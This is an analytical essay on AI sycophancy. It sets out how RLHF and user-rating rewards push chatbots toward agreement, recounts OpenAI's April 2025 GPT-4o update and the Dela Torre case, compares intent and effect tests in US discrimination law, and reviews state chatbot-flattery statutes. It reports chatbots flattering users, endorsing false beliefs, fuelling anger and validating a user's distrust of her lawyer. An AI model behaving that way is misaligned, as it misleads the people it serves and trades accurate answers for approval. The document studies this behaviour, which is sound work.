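# Should AI sycophancy be judged by training intent or by observed effect?

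## What sycophancy is and how training produces it

A chatbot is sycophantic when it shifts its answer towards what the user seems to want, even though that preference should not affect the answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured sycophancy in 11 language models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and found it both in general advice and in answers to questions about plainly bad conduct. A rule against sycophancy can address either training intent or observed effect. Training intent is what the developer was trying to achieve, or knowingly accepted, when it chose how to train and select the model. Observed effect is a measured difference that the system makes in its answers or in its users' beliefs, conduct or welfare.

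A lawsuit in Illinois is one example. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability dispute with the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen the settlement, and he refused because she had signed a release. According to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree*, a commentary on the case, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered yes. She fired her lawyers and, Nippon alleges, used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, followed by dozens of other filings. Nippon is suing OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and alleges that the company programmed it to keep users talking in order to collect training data.

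The answer was poor, but it was sycophantic only if her evident wish changed ChatGPT's verdict. We can't tell that from one conversation, because ChatGPT might have given the same verdict to someone who uploaded the letter and asked for a neutral assessment. In that case, the fault would lie in its legal judgement.

Some behaviour resembles sycophancy but isn't. Users are often right, and a model should then agree with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count only "inappropriate agreement" and label the validity of each user claim before they judge the reply. Politeness and warmth aren't sycophancy either. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose that a response is sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the response moves towards that cue, and the move makes the answer a worse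 guide to the truth, for instance by leaving a false premise unexamined. A reply that acknowledges someone's grief, or that changes because the user has produced new evidence, can meet the first two conditions without meeting the third.

Personalisation is harder to distinguish from sycophancy, and *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) describes the line between them as unclear. The Stanford commentary draws it between facts and wishes, so the answer should depend on whether Dela Torre signed a release but not on whether she hopes the release is void. In practice, personalisation can lead to sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

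To distinguish sycophancy from ignorance, an experimenter has to show that the model gives the right answer without pressure from the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) did this with 15 famous poems in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Each of the five assistants they tested could name the right poet when asked. The researchers then wrote 300 requests for analysis that credited the poems to the wrong poet, and the assistants frequently repeated the user's mistake without correcting it.

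Sycophancy also includes more than agreement. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates adopting a user's position from evaluating the user or the work too kindly, since a model can do either without the other. Cheng and colleagues go further and describe social sycophancy, which is affirming a person's actions and self-image. If a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong and the model tells her she didn't, it is flattering her by disagreeing with her, so a rule that counted only agreement with stated claims would miss it.

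### Four definitions and the purposes inside them

On 9 December 2025, a group of US state and territorial Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 AI companies about sycophantic outputs and defined sycophancy in a footnote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026), which the United Nations (2026) released on 1 July, gives another definition. The Stanford commentary gives a third, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a mathematical paper by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), gives a fourth.

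| Source | What counts as sycophancy | Purpose in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys General | A model "single-mindedly pursues human approval", for example through flattery, or by fuelling anger "in ways that were not intended" | Approval, as the model's aim; none on the developer's part |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence | Exaggerated flattery "to prolong interactions and create emotional attachment" | Longer use and attachment; whose aim remains open |
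| Stanford Law School | The system bends its assessment towards a conclusion that the user wants and that should have no bearing on it | None |
| Shapira and colleagues | The response endorses a false belief that the user's prompt conveys | None |

The attorneys general took their wording from earlier documents. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, written after the GPT-4o episode described below, had already used the phrase about pursuing human approval. The words "in ways that were not intended" come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the developer's explanation of that same episode. The definition in an enforcement letter therefore repeats a company's own denial of intent. Read literally, that clause excludes a chatbot whose maker wanted it to fuel anger, which the attorneys general can hardly have meant. The same letter also classes sycophantic outputs as dark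 patterns, designs that manipulate users, and gives "manipulating users to increase retention" as an example, which sounds intentional.

The UN panel attributes sycophancy to people's preference for agreement, a cause researchers can test, but also gives it a purpose by saying that chatbots flatter in order to prolong interactions. Chatbots have no commercial interest in long conversations, though their developers may. If the panel means the developer's goal, a regulator would need evidence from inside the company before calling anything sycophantic, whereas usage data would be enough if the panel means only that flattery has this effect.

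The other two definitions leave motive out. The Stanford test is for preference sensitivity, the change in a model's answer when only the user's apparent wish changes and the facts stay the same. Someone still has to decide which wishes ought to be irrelevant, and for a request about tone or taste they are not. Shapira and colleagues avoid the difficulty by restricting themselves to false beliefs. For a model π, they define

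S(π) = the average of A(x, y) over prompts x that convey a false belief and answers y from the model,

where A is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it does not. This is easy to measure. It says nothing about a user who wants to hear that she was right to leave her husband.

### From human ratings to agreeable answers

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing, so that it learns to continue text, and then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which runs in stages.

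People begin by comparing answers. The model produces two or more responses to a prompt, and a rater marks the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, a second network that gives every answer a single score. (Sharma and colleagues call it a preference model.) In the common Bradley–Terry form, the score r relates to the choices in this way:

P(raters prefer y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)).

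Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference of zero into a probability of 50% and a difference of half a point into 62%. In the last stage, the chatbot generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the chatbot drifts from the starting model. The score is the reward signal, which may combine several sources in a commercial system.

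This procedure rewards truthfulness only to the extent that raters notice and prefer it. Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and fitted a regression to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors. The effects were modest, with no feature changing the probability by more than about 6%, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 had a similar bias, scoring a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the most difficult misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher in 45% of cases.

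Shapira and colleagues worked out what optimisation does with such a tilt. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where β stands for how hard the developer optimises. When β is small, the rate of agreement with a false belief changes by approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers),

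with p the rate at which the starting model already agreed. The gap between the two average scores fixes the direction. If it favours agreement, more optimisation means more sycophancy. If the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, p(1 − p) is close to zero and there is little to amplify.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the starting model agrees with a user's mistake in 20 answers out of 100, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 62 times in 100, which corresponds to half a point. With β = 2, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, so the raters' mild preference doubles the model's rate of agreement to about 40 answers out of 100.

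Shapira and colleagues consider two reasons raters might prefer answers that agree with the user. A rater may find the agreeing answer kinder, or may share the user's misconception. The second effect would be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, so they conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models. They do not test the conjecture, but a thumbs-up button works this way, since users rate replies to their own prompts.

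To test how often reward favors agreement, they took factual questions, added a wrong suggestion or a challenge from the user, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Picking the top-scoring answer from increasingly large batches raised sycophancy on those prompts and lowered it on the rest. This fits the mixed result that Sharma and colleagues had reported three years earlier, when selecting answers with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two forms of sycophancy while reinforcement learning increased two. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in the model before reinforcement learning began, so the earlier stages of training must contribute to it.

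Researchers now dispute how far human raters are to blame for sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who worked at Meta, graded 41,783 examples from three preference datasets and measured how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws raters from five countries. Ties were the most common outcome, and the margin was often largest where the user was right. These results weaken the claim that raters reward flattery across the board. They weaken the formal analysis less, because it requires a gap only on some prompts, and such gaps exist. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The margin seems to depend a good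 deal on who the raters are and what instructions they receive.

Besides using human raters, developers increasingly have another language model score answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against criteria that stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than under criteria that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others, so the experiment shows that written criteria can produce sycophancy but gives little evidence of how often they do. Still, an engineer could unintentionally produce a model that flatters users by writing "be supportive" into a rubric.

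Developers can control this result. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy. The change subtracts a penalty whenever an answer endorses a false belief. This requires a way to detect agreement reliably, and they have not measured how much the penalty would lower overall quality.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is OpenAI's GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from the end of April, OpenAI wrote that it had adjusted the model's default personality to feel "more intuitive and effective". It said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, and the model drifted towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". A longer post on 2 May explained how this happened.

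The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company added that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

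Before release, the model generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts. In an A/B test, a small share of users received the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, mostly in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody had explicitly flagged it in the hands-on testing, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

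The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not only flattering people but also validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive acts. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch and to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

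OpenAI partly acknowledges a circularity in this account. Its A/B tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and thumbs ratings were also one of the new training rewards. If users like agreeable answers, a model trained on their approval will do well in a test of their approval. Cheng and colleagues later found that participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. One of OpenAI's remedies is to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is a better measure than a click but still reflects how pleased people are.

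The episode is a hard case because the behaviour appeared without any announced wish to flatter. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy at the time. Neither post would give grounds for action under a rule that considered only whether the developer wanted flattery. But training intent also covers what a developer knowingly accepts. OpenAI knew of the general risk, heard a vague warning, and released the model because users approved of it. Whether it accepted sycophancy or failed to recognise it depends on how specific a developer's knowledge must be to count as acceptance. The design objective, the quantity that training actually rewards, is clearer. It included users' approval, whatever OpenAI hoped that approval would indicate.

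An effect test is easier to start applying, since OpenAI concedes that the model's answers got worse. But the company's posts describe what the model wrote and do not measure how it affected readers. A rule about answers could be based on those posts alone, but they would not be enough to show harm to users.

Users disagreed about the cause. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some blamed a side effect of training on ratings, while many suspected a business decision to keep people using the product. OpenAI's account supports the first explanation, but OpenAI also has the strongest interest in rejecting the second. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (August 2025) lists questions for AI companies, including whether they had compared how sycophantic and non-sycophantic behaviour affect retention and paid subscriptions. OpenAI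 says its A/B tests track usage patterns, but it reports no usage figures for the April update.

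## Intent and effect in discrimination law

American judges have argued for more than fifty years about whether discrimination must be intentional to be illegal. A plaintiff must prove intent to win a claim of disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. A claim of disparate impact doesn't require proof of intent and applies when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. The claims a plaintiff can bring depend on the law they sue under. Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, allows both kinds. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds only government, allows only disparate treatment claims.

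### Two tests, two answers

The leading case on effect is the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Thirteen Black workers at a power station in Draper, North Carolina, sued their employer. The company had openly kept Black employees in its Labor Department, where every job paid less than any job in the other four operating departments. In 1965 it dropped that policy and began to require a high-school diploma from employees transferring out of Labor. On 2 July that year, the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new hires in the better-paid departments. It later let existing employees without a diploma qualify for transfer by passing tests of general intelligence and mechanical comprehension.

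Duke Power's diploma and test requirements both excluded Black workers at a far higher rate than white workers. In North Carolina in 1960, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used.

The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. Duke Power applied its rules equally to everyone and paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees finishing high school. The Supreme Court left the finding on intent in place but still ruled against the company. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". Good intentions did not excuse requirements that worked as "built-in headwinds" against minority groups and were unrelated to ability to do the job.

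Under the Court's standard of business necessity, an employer may keep a requirement that excludes Black applicants only if it can show that the requirement is related to the job. Duke Power lost because it could not show this. A vice president testified that the company expected its requirements to improve the general quality of the workforce, but nobody had seriously studied whether they predicted performance. White employees without diplomas were doing their jobs well and were promoted roughly in proportion to their numbers. The Court also said that Congress had not told employers to hire anyone because they belonged to a minority, and that preference for any group, majority or minority, remained illegal.

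Five years later, in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court declined to read the rule from *Griggs* into the Constitution. Two rejected Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., had challenged Test 21, a vocabulary and reading test with a passing score of 40 out of 80. Black candidates failed it at about four times the rate of white candidates, and the police department had not shown that it predicted job performance. The applicants did not allege that anyone had meant to exclude them. They relied on the Constitution because Title VII did not yet cover government employees when the suit began, and an appeals court applied the *Griggs* rule to decide in their favour.

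Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, reversed that decision. He pointed to earlier cases on juries, school segregation and electoral districts in which the Court had looked for a discriminatory purpose. He also doubted that a neutral test could deny equal protection to a Black applicant who failed it when a white applicant with the same score would have no complaint. Finally, he warned that a constitutional rule against unequal effects might invalidate many taxes, welfare rules and licensing requirements, because these often burden poor people more, and therefore the average Black citizen. Legislatures could still extend the effect test to new areas.

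Effects remained relevant as evidence of purpose. If a county's juries never include a Black citizen, White wrote, the pattern may be very hard to explain except by race. Here the department had actively recruited Black officers, and 44% of its new recruits since August 1969 had been Black, which was evidence against a discriminatory purpose. The majority added that Test 21 would also have met a standard like Title VII's, because a study had linked scores to success in the department's 17-week training course.

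### What counts as intent, and how to prove it

*Washington v. Davis* left open what a plaintiff has to show when a decision-maker adopted a rule knowing it would harm a group. The Supreme Court answered this question in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Helen Feeney had worked for the state for 12 years and had passed several examinations for better jobs. Each time she ranked below male veterans with lower scores, because Massachusetts law gave veterans a lifetime right to be placed ahead of every non-veteran if they passed. Fewer than 2% of women in Massachusetts were veterans.

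Feeney argued that people intend the natural and foreseeable consequences of what they do. A lower-court judge had similarly reasoned that the exclusion of women was too inevitable for the legislature to call it unintended. The Supreme Court agreed that the legislature must have known that most veterans were men, but held that a discriminatory purpose requires more than awareness of consequences. The legislature would have to have chosen the law at least partly "because of," and "not merely 'in spite of,'" its harm to women. Massachusetts wanted to reward veterans and would have done so whatever their sex.

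The majority did allow a court to infer purpose from an inevitable harm. In a footnote it called such an inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof", and found that the history of the law rebutted it. Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed with the result, reasoned that the preference was not meant to favour men because it disadvantaged about 1.9 million of them as well as 3 million women.

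Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote in dissent that a legislature trying to help one group may also want to hold back another, and that nobody can reliably tell which motive prevailed. Until 1971 the state had exempted jobs "especially calling for women" from the veterans' preference, so women kept access to clerical work while men took the better posts. Massachusetts could also have helped veterans less drastically, as most states did by adding points to their examination scores. Because the foreseeable harm fell so heavily on women, Marshall would have made the state prove that sex played no part in its policy. Discriminatory intent would still be the wrong, but the state would lose if nobody could establish its intent.

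Courts seldom get a confession, so they need other evidence. The standard list comes from the Supreme Court's *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Corp* (1977). A non-profit developer wanted to build low-cost housing in a nearly all-white suburb of Chicago, and the village refused to change the zoning of the land. Black people made up 40% of the Chicago-area residents who qualified for the housing, well above their share of the population. To decide whether race had influenced a decision like this one, a court may consider

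- how much more heavily the decision falls on one race, which is a starting point and rarely enough alone;
- the historical background, especially a series of earlier decisions made for discriminatory reasons;
- the sequence of events before the decision, such as a sudden change of zoning after news of an integrated development;
- departures from normal procedure;
- departures from the usual criteria, where the factors that normally matter favoured the opposite result;
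- statements, minutes and reports from the time and, in extraordinary cases, testimony from the people who decided.

The list is open-ended, and race only had to be *a* motivating factor. The village still won, because it had followed its usual policy on apartments and the residents' worries about property values were another explanation.

### The arguments for each test

The argument from culpability is that a finding of discrimination condemns someone, that people deserve condemnation only for wrongs they chose, and that disparate impact requires no such choice. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* (August 2026), from the US agency responsible for policing unfair and deceptive business practices, makes a version of this argument. It says nobody should have to wear "the scarlet letter of 'racist'" without clear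 evidence of motive. The argument is strong where the law punishes, but weaker where a court orders a company to drop a useless test, as the Supreme Court could in *Griggs* without doubting the company's good faith. Since 1991, Title VII has reserved compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination, so Congress has already accepted part of this argument.

A separate concern is fair notice, the principle that people should be able to tell in advance whether their conduct is legal. A company knows its own motives, but it can't easily know how each of its practices will affect every racial, religious and national group, and almost every practice affects some of them differently. The legal scholar Gail Heriot, whom the FTC cites, offered $10,000 to charity if anyone could name a job qualification from a real case that had no disparate impact on any group. By her account, she has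 never had to pay. Her offer is good evidence that a disparity alone proves little. Under *Griggs*, though, a disparity only obliges the employer to give a justification, so the law's predictability depends on how courts and agencies treat justifications. The FTC argues that the business necessity defense often gives little protection in practice, but the police department in *Washington v. Davis* satisfied a similar standard with a study of its training course.

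The third argument for an intent test is that an effect test encourages quotas. If liability depends on group statistics, the safest course for an employer is to adjust the statistics, which it can do only by taking race into account, and that is disparate treatment. President Trump's Executive Order 14281 and the FTC statement both rest heavily on this reasoning. Justice Antonin Scalia also relied on it in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), where he wrote that impact liability puts "a racial thumb on the scales". The facts of that case partly support him. The city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better, and the Court held that doing so discriminated against the candidates who passed. But an employer can also avoid liability by finding a better test, as the *Griggs* opinion recommended. How often employers choose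 quotas instead is an empirical question that the legal argument can't settle.

Supporters of an effect test point out that people who discriminate have good reason to hide it. A neutral rule can exclude a group as thoroughly as an explicit one, and outsiders can't see motives, so a law that requires proof of motive will miss many deliberate wrongs. Rinehart, in an older note in the *N.Y.U. Review of Law and Social Change*, argued that legislators no longer make discriminatory motives public and that the purpose requirement therefore places "an extraordinary burden on plaintiffs". Justice Samuel Alito's reply, which the FTC quotes, is that federal judges have "decades of experience sniffing out pretext". Judges do have the *Arlington Heights* list, but most of the items on it require records from inside the institution, and a plaintiff needs a plausible case before a court will order anyone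 to hand them over.

The argument from inherited disadvantage does not depend on hidden motives. Segregated schools had given Black workers in North Carolina a worse education, and an employer that demanded a diploma carried that disadvantage into their careers. If the diploma did not make anyone better at the work, the employer would lose nothing of value by dropping the requirement. *The Unfinished Mission of Title VII* (2022) describes the statute as economic legislation that Congress intended to remedy Black unemployment and poverty as well as prejudice. Justice Clarence Thomas objects that supporters of impact liability blame institutions for disparities that arise outside them. This is true of the facts in *Griggs*, where the Court itself traced the disparity to segregated schools. The dispute is about whether an employer may, without a business reason, extend the effects of an injustice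 it did not commit.

Liability for unjustified effects also gives institutions a reason to examine their practices. Duke Power's managers assumed that people with diplomas and good test scores made better workers. They were in the best position to check but had no reason to, since the policy did them little harm and the people it excluded had no say. Under a pure intent test, an institution that never measures the effects of its practices is safer from liability than one that does, because it can't have intended effects it didn't know about.

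#### Is impact only a way of finding hidden intent?

Some defenders give impact liability the narrower purpose of detecting hidden intent. Rohit Chopra, when he was an FTC commissioner, called it "a critical tool to uncover hidden forms of discrimination" because direct evidence of racist intent is hard to find. When the Supreme Court upheld impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, the majority gave a similar reason, among others. On this view, the wrong is still the intent. A rule that causes a large disparity and serves no business need is suspicious, and more so if the employer insists on it after someone has offered a fairer one.

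Critics reply that disparate treatment law already permits this inference. The FTC also argues that impact liability matters only when there is no evidence of intentional discrimination, so it adds only defendants who did nothing wrong. That goes too far, because a plaintiff may have some evidence of intent but not enough to prove it. Still, the critics have identified a real problem for the narrow view that impact is only evidence of intent. On that view, an employer that proved it had no discriminatory intent should win, but Duke Power persuaded two courts that it had none and still lost.

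Supporters of the broader view accept that conclusion. They read *Griggs* as a case about removing needless barriers, which a court could order whatever the employer intended. The facts fit either account. The company added tests on the day open discrimination became illegal, which raises the suspicion that it wanted to keep discriminating, and *Arlington Heights* later approved this kind of evidence. But the Court in *Griggs* did not rely on the timing. Its stated reasoning would have applied equally to a company with no history of exclusion, so long as the tests excluded Black applicants and served no purpose.

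### The law in December 2026

The federal executive branch has mostly stopped supporting disparate-impact liability, though much of the underlying law survives. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", which set a policy of eliminating such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing statutes and regulations to the extent that they include it.

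The agencies complied. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the parts of its regulations that barred its grant recipients from using practices with discriminatory effects. The law firm Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* also lists steps by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Justice Department lawyers concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers lending, is best read as forbidding only intentional discrimination. On 9 June 2026 the department issued an opinion on Title VII, reasoning that the Constitution bars the federal government from coercing employers into decisions motivated by race.

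On 7 August, the FTC also resolved to bring no more disparate-impact claims, and no discrimination claims of any kind under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. It will still bring disparate-treatment claims over credit. The FTC adopted this policy by two votes to none and agreed to relax some obligations it had imposed on car dealers. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, in American Banker, explains that the commission has only two members, both Republicans, because President Trump dismissed the two Democrats in March 2025. The Supreme Court upheld his power to do so in June 2026. *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, by the advocacy group Free Press, condemns the policy as an attack on civil-rights enforcement.

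None of this repeals a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII in 1991, and, as American Banker notes, neither an agency nor the president can remove it. Workers can still sue their employers for disparate impact, although they can expect less help from the federal government. The FTC also acknowledges that its statement binds neither the public nor the commission and does not displace state law. Several states have their own effect-based rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in hiring or promotion in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group.

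Outside the United States, the effect test is well established under the name of indirect discrimination. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a practice that puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The EU's Race Equality Directive (2000) has a similar test, which requires the means to be "appropriate and necessary". In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic-minority and older officials had passed a promotion test at lower rates than their colleagues, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that claimants had to prove the disadvantage but not its cause. In *Feeney*, by contrast, a disadvantage that everyone understood and foresaw was not enough to establish discrimination.

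### What carries over to sycophancy

The distinction between acting "because of" an effect and acting "in spite of" it helps classify chatbot developers. Suppose a developer chooses the more flattering of two models because it has found that flattery keeps people subscribed. It has acted "because of" the flattery, which is its means of making money. Another developer chooses the same model for its high user ratings, knowing that it flatters but preferring that it didn't. That developer has acted "in spite of" the flattery and would have no forbidden purpose under *Feeney*. Training intent covers both developers, since it includes what a developer knowingly accepted. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update places the company in the second category at most, so a sycophancy rule copied from constitutional law would probably not cover the best-documented case.

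The kinds of evidence listed in *Arlington Heights* apply well to AI developers. The Supreme Court was reluctant to make public officials testify because judges would then be intruding on another branch of government, and a software company has no such protection. The argument about unexamined practices also applies. Duke Power never studied its tests, and OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process when it launched the April update. If only intent counted, a developer without such an evaluation would have a reason not to build one.

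Other parts of the analogy fail because sycophancy has no protected group. A chatbot that flatters everyone equally produces no disparity between races or sexes, so the argument from inherited disadvantage does not apply. The quota objection and Scalia's constitutional worry don't apply either, because a developer can make its model less flattering without treating any user differently because of race. If a model flattered one racial group more than another, ordinary discrimination law might become relevant. People who oppose disparate impact for these reasons could therefore support an effect test for sycophancy without contradicting themselves. Even the FTC, in the statement that rejects disparate impact, defines an unfair practice under Section 5 by its effects, without mentioning intent. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid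 and that no benefit outweighs.

Sycophancy also differs from discrimination in that its recipients often enjoy it. The workers at Duke Power's Dan River plant knew which jobs they could not get, and they sued. A user may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that has endorsed a bad decision. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to the size of the problem, and a regulator that measures welfare by satisfaction may record the harm as a benefit. But unlike the workers, who had not asked to be kept in the Labor Department, some users ask for encouragement because they want it, so liking it is not always a mistake.

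In *Griggs* the Court compared the proportions of Black and white workers who could meet a requirement, whereas a test of preference sensitivity compares two answers from the same model. This is easier in one respect, because anyone with access to a chatbot can repeat a question and change only the answer the user appears to want, while nobody can repeat a job interview and change only the applicant's race. Thomas's objection about outside causes is therefore much weaker here, but it applies again when the investigator measures harm to users. For example, lonely people may turn to chatbots more often, and their loneliness will then show up in the data whether or not the chatbot made it worse.

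A test of preference sensitivity, which repeats a question and changes only the answer the user wants, is also closer to a test for disparate *treatment* than to one for disparate impact. Investigators who suspect a landlord of racial discrimination use the same design when they send matched applicants who differ only in race and see whether the landlord treats them differently. Different treatment is strong evidence of what the landlord intended. A chatbot that treats users differently leaves its developers' purpose unknown, because the developers are separate from the system they trained, and training may not produce the behavior they intended.

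## How current rules on chatbot flattery are worded

Most American law written specifically for chatbots comes from the states. In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compare statutes on companion chatbots, which hold ongoing, human-like conversations with users. All twelve states require companies that offer these chatbots to the public to disclose that the chatbot is a machine and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide.

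Four states also restrict praise or flattery. The earliest law is the Washington State Legislature's *An Act Relating to regulation of artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026), or HB 2225. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), or SB 5, followed in May. California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). CalMatters (2026) publishes the text. New York's governor signed S9051-B, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), on 28 October. The clauses are short, and small differences in wording determine what a prosecutor would have to prove.

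| State | Operative words | The operator's duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" | Reasonable measures to prohibit it | 1 January 2027 |
| Connecticut | A "manipulative technique that is intended to extend interaction", such as "excessively praising such user" | Preventive measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" | 1 January 2027 |
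| California | "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" | Reasonable measures to prevent it | 1 July 2027 |
| New York | "flattery or sycophancy with the user" | Not to provide the feature | 1 January 2027 |

None of these clauses was in force in early December 2026, so no court has interpreted them. All four protect people under 18, so they would not directly help an adult such as Graciela Dela Torre, who asked ChatGPT whether her lawyer was gaslighting her. The California and New York clauses do protect some adults indirectly. In California, an operator must either determine its users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. In New York, an operator may provide the listed features only if it has used an approved method to check whether the user is a minor and does not know the user to be one.

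### Praise with a purpose

Washington's clause appears in a list of "manipulative engagement techniques", only some of which are worded using "designed". The list includes imitating a romantic partner and encouraging a child to withhold information from her parents, whatever the reason. Praise counts only if it is excessive and has one of the two stated purposes. This distinction is sensible because a chatbot has many good reasons to praise a child but no good reason to act as a child's romantic partner.

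To win, the state would have to show that the operator's measures were inadequate and that the praise they failed to stop was "designed" to create attachment or prolong use. That purpose is hard to prove when nobody chose the flattery. If training on users' ratings produces a model that flatters excessively, the operator can answer that it wanted satisfied users and designed nothing to keep them talking. OpenAI could have said this about its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The state could reply that the same list covers techniques that "cause" a chatbot to prolong an emotional relationship, so "designed" may refer to how the praise works rather than what anyone intended. But a court would probably hesitate to ignore the word "designed" in this clause, since the legislature left it out of others.

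Connecticut's wording also leaves unclear whose intention matters. The operator must prevent the chatbot from using a technique "intended to extend interaction", and the intention is presumably the operator's. But the operator may have bought its model from another company, which chose the training data and the reward signal. Connecticut excludes a company that supplies a model to someone else, to the extent that the supplier doesn't solely determine how users will encounter it. The law may therefore not cover the company that knows why the model flatters, and the operator can truthfully say that it didn't intend to extend interaction. This problem doesn't arise when one company trains the model and runs the app, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

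The reward signal also matters more in Connecticut than the text suggests, because the law could treat two chatbots with identical outputs differently depending on what their operators rewarded. Suppose an operator rewards its model for longer sessions, and the model learns to praise children because praise makes them stay. The operator may never have thought about praise, but it intended to extend interaction, and a court could find that enough. If the operator had rewarded thumbs-up ratings instead, the model might have learned the same behaviour, but the state would have much more trouble proving the purpose the statute requires.

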